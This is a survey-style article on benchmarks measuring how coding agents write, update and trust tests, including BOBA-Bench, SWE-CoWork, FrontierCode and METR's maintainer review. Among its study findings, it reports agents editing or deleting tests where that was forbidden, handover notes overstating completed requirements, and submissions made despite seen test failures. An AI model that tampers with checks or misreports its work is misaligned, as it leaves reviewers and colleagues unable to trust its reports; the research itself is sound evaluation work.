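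TEBench probably makes agents look somewhat worse at finding stale tests than they are. It counts a passing test as stale if the developer edited it in the same change, but developers also edit tests to tidy them up or to add an optional check. An agent that reasonably left such a test alone would lose marks. The models it tested are also from early 2026. On SWE Atlas, Sonnet 4.6 completed 31.8% of the tasks, less than half the share Fable 5.1 later completed, so newer agents may find more stale tests too.

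### When the agent knows which tests to change

Agents do much better when told where to look. *TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) contains 1,255 tasks from the history of open-source Java projects. In 746 of them, the agent has to write new tests for a code change, and in 509 it has to update tests that the change broke. The prompt lists the changed functions and names the tests to write or update. The benchmark leaves out tests that still passed after the change, because developers might have edited them for many reasons, so it does not measure whether agents can find stale tests.

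A new test has to fail on the old code and pass on the new code, while an updated test only has to pass on the new code. With every task weighted equally, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, with Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded on 77.5% of new tests, and on 74.4% and 74.6% of updates, respectively. Weighting every test equally instead gives about 71% for new tests and 86% for updates, so it is unclear which job is harder.

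Most of the unsuccessful new tests ran without trouble but also passed on the old code, which happened with 19.9% of the new tests from both agents. For example, one project changed a function that detects `eval(...)`. The function used to recognise the expression only when it was the whole text, and now finds it anywhere in a longer rule. A test that gives the function just `eval(test)` passes before and after the change. To check the new behaviour, the test has to put the expression inside a longer rule, as one of the developer's assertions does.

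The tests that passed detected faults about as well as the developers' own. New tests from Claude Code had an average mutation score of 56.6%, compared with 54.2% for the developers' tests of the same changes. For updated tests, the scores were 44.6% and 46.2%. The mutants were simple and limited to ten per file, but the comparison suggests that an agent working on a clearly defined change can match ordinary professional practice.

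The agents were less successful at writing new tests for more recent changes to the projects. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents generalise poorly to code newer than most of their training data. Success at updating existing tests did not show this decline, perhaps because updates follow more regular patterns.

Cost may also limit how often teams use agents for this work. Each agent could spend about $3 per task. Counting every task that cost more than $1 as a failure lowers Claude Code's success rate on updates from 86% to 55% but hardly changes Gemini CLI's. This calculation probably exaggerates the drop, because an agent told it had only $1 might have spent less.

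Earlier models did much worse with less help. *TAM-Eval* (Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,539 tasks in Python, Java and Go. Each task was to write new tests, repair damaged ones or update old ones. For the updating tasks, the researchers paired the current code with an earlier version of its test file. The models saw only these two files and the same general instruction for every task, so they had to work out what was wrong. They could not explore the project as an agent would.

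GPT-5 did best, with a pass rate of 30.7% on the first attempt and 42.4% when given error messages and up to three attempts. Its changes raised the mutation score by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Updating tests was the hardest of the three tasks, and every model improved the mutation score less on it than on the other two. For most models, more than 60% of the invalid results were tests that failed when run. GPT-5's pass rate ranged from 20.4% in Python to 67.8% in Go. Much of the difficulty was therefore in getting tests to run, which later agents do far more reliably.

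Keeping tests up to date matters more as agents make successive changes to the same code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) followed agents through sequences of three tasks that built on their own earlier work. At most 24% of the sequences stayed fully correct to the end. The structure of the earlier code did not predict whether it would hinder the next task, but failures in the earlier tests did. The paper recommends keeping the tests from previous tasks and running them after every change an agent makes. This will catch old behaviour the agent has broken, but only where the old tests still check it.

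## Do coding agents notice their own mistakes?

Coding agents almost always test their work before they report it as done, but passing those tests is weak evidence that the work is right. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) followed ten agents through long series of programming requests. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, and on 59% of the requests they got wrong, they had submitted after a test run with no failures. A silent miss occurs when an agent reports a task as done but hidden tests show that it is wrong. The agent then starts its next task from the faulty code.

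### Do agents solve more tasks when they write tests?

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 attempts to fix the 500 reported issues in SWE-bench Verified. All the agents used the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent, whose instructions recommend testing edge cases but let the model decide whether and how to do so. The models differed greatly in how often they wrote a test file, and those that did so most often did not solve the most issues.

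| Model | Issues for which it wrote a test file | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

These models differ in many other ways, so the table alone cannot show whether tests help. The researchers therefore changed the instructions for four of them. They told GPT-5.2 to write at least one new test file, and it did so for nearly every issue. It solved 359 issues under both sets of instructions, although 27 issues changed from unsolved to solved and another 27 changed the other way. Gemini 3 Pro solved 5 fewer issues when asked for tests. When told not to write tests, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer issues and DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer.

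None of these differences is statistically significant, but the experiment does not rule out a modest benefit. For Kimi, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Leaving out the tests also reduced computation, with Kimi reading 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes).

Many of the test files hardly tested anything. On issues it solved, Opus 4.5 wrote about four print statements for every assertion. Printing can help an agent learn how unfamiliar code behaves, but a printed value never makes a test fail, so the agent has to notice that the value is wrong. Agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment measures the value of new test files, not of testing in general. All six models date from 2025, and each ran only once under each set of instructions.

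*SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that giving GPT-5.4 tests written to reproduce the reported bug did not help it fix more bugs, although such tests should be more useful than a script that prints values. On 100 bugs from the same benchmark, the agent fixed 74 with its usual workflow, in which it tries to reproduce the bug itself. When the researchers supplied tests from three specialised generators and had the agent work towards passing them, it fixed 71, 71 and 73. The results hardly changed even on bugs for which the supplied test was a true fail-to-pass test, meaning one that fails before the correct fix and passes after it.

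One bug in Django, a framework for building websites, shows why. Chinese characters in a data field appeared as escape codes on both the page for editing the field and the page for viewing it. The generated test checked only the editing page. The agent fixed that page, saw the test pass and submitted its work, but the viewing page still showed the codes.

SWE-Doctor, the system Guo and colleagues built in response, writes a separate test for each behaviour described in the bug report. It then runs the tests in a debugger and gives the agent a record of where and how each failure arises. Averaged over five models, this raised the share of bugs fixed from 50.5% to 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but only from 73.7% to 75.7% on SWE-bench Verified. In a smaller experiment with 50 bugs, the full system fixed 56%, compared with 48% without the debugger and 46% to 48% with only one generated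 test per bug. So tests seem to help more when they cover the whole report and the agent examines why they fail.

### Does a better testing technique help?

If agents test badly by default, a user might ask for a better method. Luu tried this in 2026 by having GPT-5.6 Sol write a program for Zstd, a data compression format, from its public specification. He compared 26 prompts and four longer sets of instructions, running each 160 times. Some prompts named a technique, such as test-driven development, in which the programmer writes each test before the code. One gave no advice on testing, and another said only to make no mistakes. He counted how many programs passed every hidden test.

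No technique clearly beat the prompt without advice. Asking for test-driven development doubled the number of tests but produced worse programs. The agents often knew which parts were risky and still chose inputs that could not expose a fault there. For example, Zstd reads some data in the reverse of the order it writes them. One agent flagged this as a risk and then tested it with a palindrome, which is the same in both directions. Another part of the format splits data into four streams, and some agents tested it with four identical streams, so their tests would have passed even if the program had mixed up the streams.

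The agents also repeated their mistakes when they checked their own work. When a prompt asked them to audit their code after writing it, they did so in 152 of 160 runs, and in 151 they reported a problem and changed something, but they often made the same error in the audit as in the code. When Luu asked for two independent implementations to compare, the agents wrote the same implementation twice, with the same bug. Other agents used a mathematical solver to prove facts about a calculation but still programmed the calculation wrongly. An agent that misunderstands the specification can build the same error into both its code and its checks, so the checks will not reveal it.

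The techniques themselves may be sound. One is fuzzing, which means running a program on many randomly generated inputs. Most agents fed in random bytes, which the program rejected immediately. But in 10 of the 160 runs, the agent generated random inputs with a realistic structure, and it found real bugs in five of those runs.

Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking, and the experiment used only one model and mostly one program. However, Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* reports similar results for IMAP, a protocol for reading email, with 40 runs per prompt.

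Some experienced programmers report that agents do better when a knowledgeable person guides their testing. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a workflow with heavy testing and no code review that produced higher quality than any review-based workflow he knows of. Willison finds that asking agents to try out the code by hand often reveals problems that the automated tests missed. Neither has measured the effect in a controlled comparison.

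### Twenty requests in a row

Most benchmarks give an agent a single task on code that people wrote. In everyday use, one request follows another, and an undetected mistake stays in the code. In the online shop, an agent might wrongly charge for shipping on an order of exactly 50. If it is then asked to add a message telling customers how much more they need to spend for free shipping, it might reuse the wrong limit.

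BOBA-Bench, which Cuadron and Gupta built at Amazon, measures what happens in such a series. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request comes from a stretch of history in which the developers changed both the code and its tests. Language models wrote each request's specification from the developers' tests, without seeing the developers' code. The median specification has about 490 words, and the developers' solution typically changed 73 lines.

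The agent receives the requests one at a time, each in a new conversation. It has the code from its earlier work but no memory of the earlier requests. After each submission, the hidden tests for that request and every earlier request run on the code. The agent never receives the results, and the next request arrives whether or not the last one succeeded.

A chain is complete if the program passes all the hidden tests after request 20. The agents completed 51% of the chains, averaged over ten models with eight attempts at each chain. In just under 40% of attempts, they also passed every request on the first submission and never broke anything that had worked.

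| Model | Chains complete at the end | Chains with no failure at any step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% |

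The comparison does not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Google models. All ten models ran in mini-SWE-agent, but a richer scaffold probably would not have improved their results. Four of the models also ran 58 of the chains in Codex and two other scaffolds, and none completed more chains there.

### Why 95% becomes 51%

The same agents complete about 95% of requests when they start from code that has passed its hidden tests. The fall from 95% to 51% looks like a collapse, but simple multiplication would produce an even larger one. If an agent fails each request with the same probability, and each failure is independent of the others, then

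**share of chains with no failure = (1 − failure rate)²⁰**

A failure rate of 3% leaves 54% of chains without a failure. At 5% the share is 36%, and at 6% it is 29%.

The agents' first failures follow this pattern closely. When all their earlier work in a chain was correct, agents failed between 3% and 6% of requests, depending on the model, and the rate rose only slightly towards the end of the chain. For Opus 5.5, the formula gives 56.8% of chains without a failure, compared with 55.7% in its first attempts. For Opus 4.8, the figures are 28.7% and 27.5%. The match is close partly because the failure rates come from the same chains, but it still shows that agents did not become much less reliable as the chain grew, as long as their earlier work was correct.

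More chains are complete at the end than the formula predicts because the formula treats every failure as permanent. Among the agents' first attempts, 1,697 chains had a failure at some point, but in 360 of them the program passed every test by the end. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, usually within one or two requests.

Requests also differ in difficulty, which an average failure rate doesn't show. On their first attempts, all ten models completed 46 of the chains and none completed 44. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would have fallen into either group. When two models both failed a chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time, compared with an expected 5%. Trying again therefore helps less than the average suggests. If every attempt had an independent 51% chance of success, nearly every chain would be completed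 at least once in eight attempts, but only 71% were.

### How much of the failure belongs to the agents?

When different models fail at the same request, the request may be hard or its specification may be incomplete. Two models each tried the draft requests, starting from the developers' code, and both failed on a fifth of the requests that ended up in the benchmark. Cuadron and Gupta kept these requests if they found no gap in the specification or had rewritten it. Three language models had to agree that each specification contained enough information to pass the hidden tests, but no person had reviewed the specifications when the paper appeared.

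A language model later re-examined the suspicious cases among the 4,787 failed requests in the agents' first attempts. It attributed 795 failures, about a sixth of the total, to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. If the benchmark is at fault for a sixth of all failures, a measured failure rate of 5% would correspond to a true rate of about 4.2%, and the share of chains without a failure would rise from 36% to 43%.

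Starting a new conversation for each request also makes the task harder. In earlier runs that kept one conversation open for the whole chain, Fable 5 passed all 20 requests in 65.7% of chains, compared with 36.4% in its first attempts with new conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 52.1% and 36.1%. The comparison is rough because the runs differed in some other settings, but a developer who keeps the agent in one conversation may well see fewer failures than the main results suggest.

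The benchmark also doesn't show how well people would do. The developers' code passes every hidden test, but only because the tests came from the developers and the researchers removed chains in which the developers' code failed. A programmer who received the same specifications and no feedback would also make mistakes. The projects are all in Python and mostly small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of the first chain, so failure rates may be quite different in large commercial software.

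### Is the code worse, or just unchecked?

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether agents do badly late in a chain because their own code is messy and hard to extend. They had agents attempt the same request starting from the developers' code and starting from their own code, which they had produced by retrying every earlier request until the hidden tests passed. Across eleven models, the success rate from the agent's code was between 3.6 percentage points lower and 0.8 points higher than from the developers' code, with an average difference of one point. The comparison leaves out parts of chains where an agent could not get all its earlier work to pass, so it probably underrepresents the hardest projects. Still, it suggests that agents build almost as well on their own code as on human code once something has confirmed that their code is correct.

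After a silent miss, by contrast, the failure rate on the next request rose by an average of 18 percentage points. The researchers let agents continue from the faulty code and counted only failures of the next request's own tests, so the old mistake could not count twice. Some of the increase arises because hard requests tend to come together, so for three models the researchers also measured how often the agent failed the same requests when it started from the developers' code.

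| Model | Failure rate after verified work | Same requests as in the last column, from the developers' code | Failure rate after a silent miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The last two columns cover the same requests, so comparing them is fair. Starting from faulty code clearly made failure more likely for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. For Fable 5, the difference of about nine points could be due to chance, and roughly half of its apparent increase came from harder requests. This fits the study of successive changes at the end of the previous section, in which earlier test failures predicted later problems but the structure of the code did not.

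### How agents break their own work

In about 44% of first failures, the agent broke something that had worked before (a regression). In 85% of these cases, it broke behaviour from an earlier request in the same chain. The new feature often worked, so a benchmark that tested only the current request would have counted the attempt as a success.

One example comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. In request 8, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly added three new ways to register a command. Its task in request 9 was to make them work in combination. Before editing, the agent searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve. It found that the features dated from the latest change, which was its own, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned the features so that the combination worked, but two no longer registered a command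 when used alone. All the visible tests of that part of the library passed, and the mistake remained for the rest of the chain.

In another chain, Fable 5 undid correct work to satisfy outdated tests. The project was lkml, which reads and writes files in a data-modelling language. Request 2 had changed the output so that a name no longer had a colon after it. The agent should then have updated two old tests that still expected the colon, but it did not. While working on an unrelated function for request 4, it saw these tests fail, put the colon back and reported that all 87 tests passed. The colon was gone again after request 7.

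Across the ten agents, 8.3% of submissions that followed a passing test run were wrong, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. This implies a rate of about 9% for submissions without a passing run, so a passing run lowered the risk only slightly. In at least 43 of 300 silent misses sampled from earlier runs of five models, the agent's own output named a test that was failing when the agent last saw it run and that also failed in the hidden grading.

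### Can another model find the mistake?

A team might ask a second model to review each change. To measure how well this works, Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models judge 2,180 finished pieces of work without knowing who had written them. Half were wrong, and each of these was paired with a correct one by the same model for the same request. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

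Most reviewers accepted far too many wrong versions. Opus 5.5 was the best overall, yet it accepted 77% of them and rejected 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong versions, but it also rejected 58% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra and the other two OpenAI models each accepted between 68% and 82% of their own wrong versions, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models.

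Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submissions are wrong. A reviewer with Opus 5.5's error rates would flag about 12 of them, along with about 74 of the 950 correct ones. A developer would have to investigate about 86 flagged submissions to find the 12 wrong ones, and about 38 wrong submissions would still get through.

The experiment was harder than ordinary review because the agents had already corrected the mistakes they noticed before submitting their work. It included no human reviewers, but programmers may also struggle with such subtle errors. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, they recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions. The result mainly shows that the mistakes an agent misses are also hard for other models to find.

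### What one message can fix

Agents can repair some of their mistakes when told that something is wrong. In a further experiment, whenever hidden tests failed after one of the first 19 requests, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent that external verification had failed and asked it to fix the code, without identifying the problem. The agent had one chance to fix it before the next request.

The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained the most, from 46.4% to 68.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only about one percentage point. The message also raised the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points. This was probably because the agent had to repair the code in a new conversation, without remembering how it had written it.

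A successful repair seems to remove most of the harm to later work. In the runs with one continuous conversation, Fable 5 failed 5.7% of the requests that followed a successful repair and 22.7% of those that followed an unsuccessful one. But the agent probably repaired the easier mistakes, so the repair may not explain the whole difference.

More specific feedback works better than more attempts. Opus 5.5 fixed 16.8% of its misses after one bare message and 28.8% after up to four. When the message also named the failing tests, it fixed 44.5% in a single attempt. In the continuous conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 still had more than 40% of their misses left after eight bare messages. Agents often cannot find a mistake even when they know it exists, so failing to notice mistakes is only part of the problem.

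In these experiments, the warnings came from the hidden tests and were right by definition. A real source of warnings, such as a user who tries out each feature, will sometimes complain about correct work. In a simulation of this on 100 chains, Opus 5.5 completed 69% with no warnings and 76% with accurate ones. When it also received a false alarm after half of its correct submissions, it completed 67%, so the benefit disappeared. With a false alarm after one in ten correct submissions, it completed 71%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from either 69% or 76%.

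## Does code that passes its tests count as finished work?

Most of the results so far measure whether code passes hidden tests, but software teams usually want more. Their work has to meet up to three standards: the change passes its tests, a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) would accept it, and the whole assignment is complete.

Suppose the owner of the online shop wants free shipping to start at 60 instead of 50. An agent changes the number in the shipping function, and the updated tests pass. A maintainer might still reject the change because the project keeps all such limits in one settings file. If the agent moves the number there, the maintainer may accept the change, but the work is unfinished if the basket page still advertises free shipping from 50, or if the warehouse manager wanted an exception for heavy parcels and the agent never asked.

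### Would a maintainer accept the change?

The evaluation group METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for three projects in SWE-bench Verified, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers, who did not know which patches came from AI, either accepted each one or requested changes. METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. This seems fair, since a side check of 27 issues found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

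Maintainers also differ in what they accept, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A single maintainer judged all the pytest patches, so one person's standards may explain part of the larger gap there.

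Some of the rejected patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, or failed to fix the reported problem even though they passed the tests. GPT-5 had considerably more trouble with code quality than the Claude models. Most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality.

METR also expressed the gap as a difference in time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by maintainers. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length. METR found only weak evidence that maintainer acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores.

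The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It suspects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. The review was lenient in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore whether a patch included proper tests.

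### FrontierCode and its blocking criteria

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision whether to accept a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who each spent over 40 hours per task. A patch has to solve the problem without breaking existing features, pass the project's automatic build and formatting checks, and include tests that fail on the original code. It should also change only what it needs to and follow the project's conventions. Programs check most of these criteria, and a language model judges code quality.

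The maintainers marked some criteria as blockers, meaning that they would refuse a patch that failed any of them. Such a patch scores zero. Any other patch receives a weighted share of the points for all the criteria. The share of acceptable patches is therefore at least as high as the average score, and usually higher.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%.

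One task shows how a patch can work and still fail. The agent had to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go there. The maintainer had made consistent use of the function a condition for accepting the patch, so it scored zero. Another maintainer might have accepted it and asked for a correction later.

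Scores have risen since June, although Cognition has also revised the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision that still reports results for the 100 hardest tasks. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version, which draws tasks from 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. Its model solutions change 89% more lines on average. The table shows selected scores from both versions, with each model at its best reasoning setting.

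| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1, hardest 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Much of the added difficulty comes from what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent can infer from the request and the code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

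FrontierCode 2.0 probably sets a higher standard than the projects did. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, and Cognition's reviewers often found special cases the original developers had overlooked. Some of the developers' original changes would presumably fail the benchmark too.

Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, since it trains coding models. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes one of them, SWE-2, by its score on FrontierCode 1.1, which was within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's. SWE-2 then lost more than half its score on version 2.0. Kimi K3, the model on which SWE-2 is based, lost about as many points, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks. Cognition said in June that it had no plans to publish the tasks, which keeps them out of training data but makes them harder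 for outsiders to check. One independent tester now runs version 2.0 itself for Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, with three attempts at each of 132 tasks.

Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench shows a similar gap between working code and acceptable code. It reports a "basic" solve rate and a stricter "tasteful" one that also considers design and code quality. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate of four models in July, at 56.8%, but the lowest tasteful rate, at 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 had 46.5% and 29.1%. A team choosing among the four by test results alone would have picked the model whose work was least often acceptable. In an update later that month, Ehrenberg (2026) put the best tasteful rate at 34.7%, shared by Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

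### Requirements held by 26 colleagues

FrontierCode gives the agent a short description of one change, but an engineer in a company often has to find out first what the change should be. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) is a benchmark that includes this step. It has 101 assignments in 101 real codebases, each set in a simulated company where the agent has 26 colleagues. The colleagues have different responsibilities, each knows only part of what the agent needs, and some of the evidence conflicts.

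According to Cornelißen (2026), *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, the agent starts with a handoff of about 200 words and has eight hours. It can read a project board, documents, old chats and earlier code changes, but the important requirements are spread across six colleagues on average. At the end it writes a handover note. The jobs are large, and the model solution adds an average of nearly 3,000 lines in 60 files.

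GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the fail-to-pass tests and completed 8 of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages, so it obtained only about 2% of the requirements they held.

On average, Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about an item on the project board to the colleague responsible for it, yet it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that in 153 of the 450 cases where colleagues asked it to wait, it never came back to the question.

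In 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, Opus 5.5 knew the requirement but implemented it wrongly or incompletely. In 49 runs, it stopped before the work was finished.

The handover notes were unreliable too. Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as completed, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. Agents also changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that explicitly prohibited changing existing tests. A colleague taking over the work therefore could not fully rely on either the notes or the old test suite.

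The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start to see how much the missing information mattered. Both passed about 16 percentage points more of the fail-to-pass tests, which took GPT-6 Astra to almost 79%, but neither completed any more assignments. Better communication would help these agents pass more tests, but to finish more assignments they would still have to build and check everything correctly.

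A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays the colleagues in SWE-CoWork, and real people might answer differently. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which describes a similar simulated company, cautions that its artificial coworkers may be more cooperative or patient than people. If the same is true of SWE-CoWork, finding the requirements would be harder in a real company. But a real colleague might also remind the agent of a question it had forgotten. The detailed analysis of failures covers only Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Astra classified the agents' behaviour, so those shares are less certain than the test results.

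### Ten tasks from private companies

All these benchmarks use open-source code, which models may have seen during training. Private code removes most of that advantage. In 2025, Scale Labs found that models did worse on SWE-bench Pro's private codebases than on its public ones. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. The private tasks may also have been harder for other reasons.

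Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a newer test on code that the company licensed from private businesses. In September 2026, eight agents attempted each of ten tasks eight times, for 640 runs in all.

| Model | Scaffold | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
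| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 16.2% |

In one task, a billing service issues every invoice without tax. Some businesses using the service set their own tax rate, others need a rate from an outside tax provider, and the rest collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the provider rejects an address, the agent's code has to report the problem but still issue the invoice. After a customer pays, the code has to report the sale to the provider. Invoices between European businesses must also show both sides' VAT numbers. An agent's code could calculate every rate correctly and still leave the company with incomplete tax records if it doesn't report the sales.

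Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Fable 5.1 had four more successful runs out of 80 than GPT-6 Astra, and repeated runs of one task are weak evidence of how an agent would do on other tasks. As an extreme example, an agent that always solved four of the tasks and never solved the other six would score 40%. If the ten tasks were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks would run from about 12% to 74%. The results suggest that the leading agents often failed at this kind of work in September, but don't provide a reliable ranking of agents with similar scores.

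### Does all-or-nothing scoring hide useful work?

SWE-CoWork counts an assignment as incomplete whether the agent meets 19 of 20 requirements or does nothing, so a completion rate of 8% is poor evidence that agents do only 8% of the work. Failures add up as they did in the chains of 20 requests. An agent that met each of 20 independent requirements 79% of the time would complete only about 1% of such assignments. An agent can therefore improve a great deal before its completion rate rises, which is probably why GPT-6 Astra passed many more tests with full requirements but completed no more assignments.

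Stripe found a similar pattern when it tested agents on connecting software to its payment system. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents scored 78.1% on average but met all the required checks in only 29.4% of their runs.

Strict scoring does not explain the whole gap between passing tests and acceptance. METR also used a looser standard, which counted a patch as successful if it passed the tests and the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. By the looser standard, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores. Many of the patches that passed the tests therefore needed more than small fixes.

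Strict scoring does not always produce low scores either. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated workdays of general office work, each with 15 colleagues, a company handbook and a project shared by several departments. A day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models solved fewer than 20%. Office work differs from programming, so these figures do not predict how the same models would do on SWE-CoWork. But Fable 5.2 is newer than both SWE-CoWork leaders, and its result is a reason not to treat their completion rates as a lasting limit.

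The value of partial work depends on who finishes it. A developer who knows the project may save days by starting from code that passes 63% of the tests, if the code is sound enough to build on and the missing parts are easy to find. When nobody will check the work, the stricter count is more informative. In the billing task, a company that used the agent's code without checking it might not discover the unreported sales until its tax return failed to match its invoices.

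## How much of the measured gap comes from the benchmarks?

Errors in a benchmark can make coding agents look weaker or stronger than they are. Broken tasks reject correct work and lower the scores, while weak hidden tests, leaked solutions and cheating raise them. Few benchmarks of test writing show how well a person would do, so a low score may reflect a hard task more than a weak agent.

### Tasks that reject correct code

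By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a person.

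In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details of the developer's own solution. The tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour missing from the description. For example, one change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

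The flawed tasks are about 82 of the 500, or 16%. If no agent could solve any of them fairly, the highest score possible without cheating would be about 84%, only about 3 points above the 80.9% that models had reached. Flaws are probably rarer among the tasks that models usually solve. METR's side check found only one such case in 27 issues.

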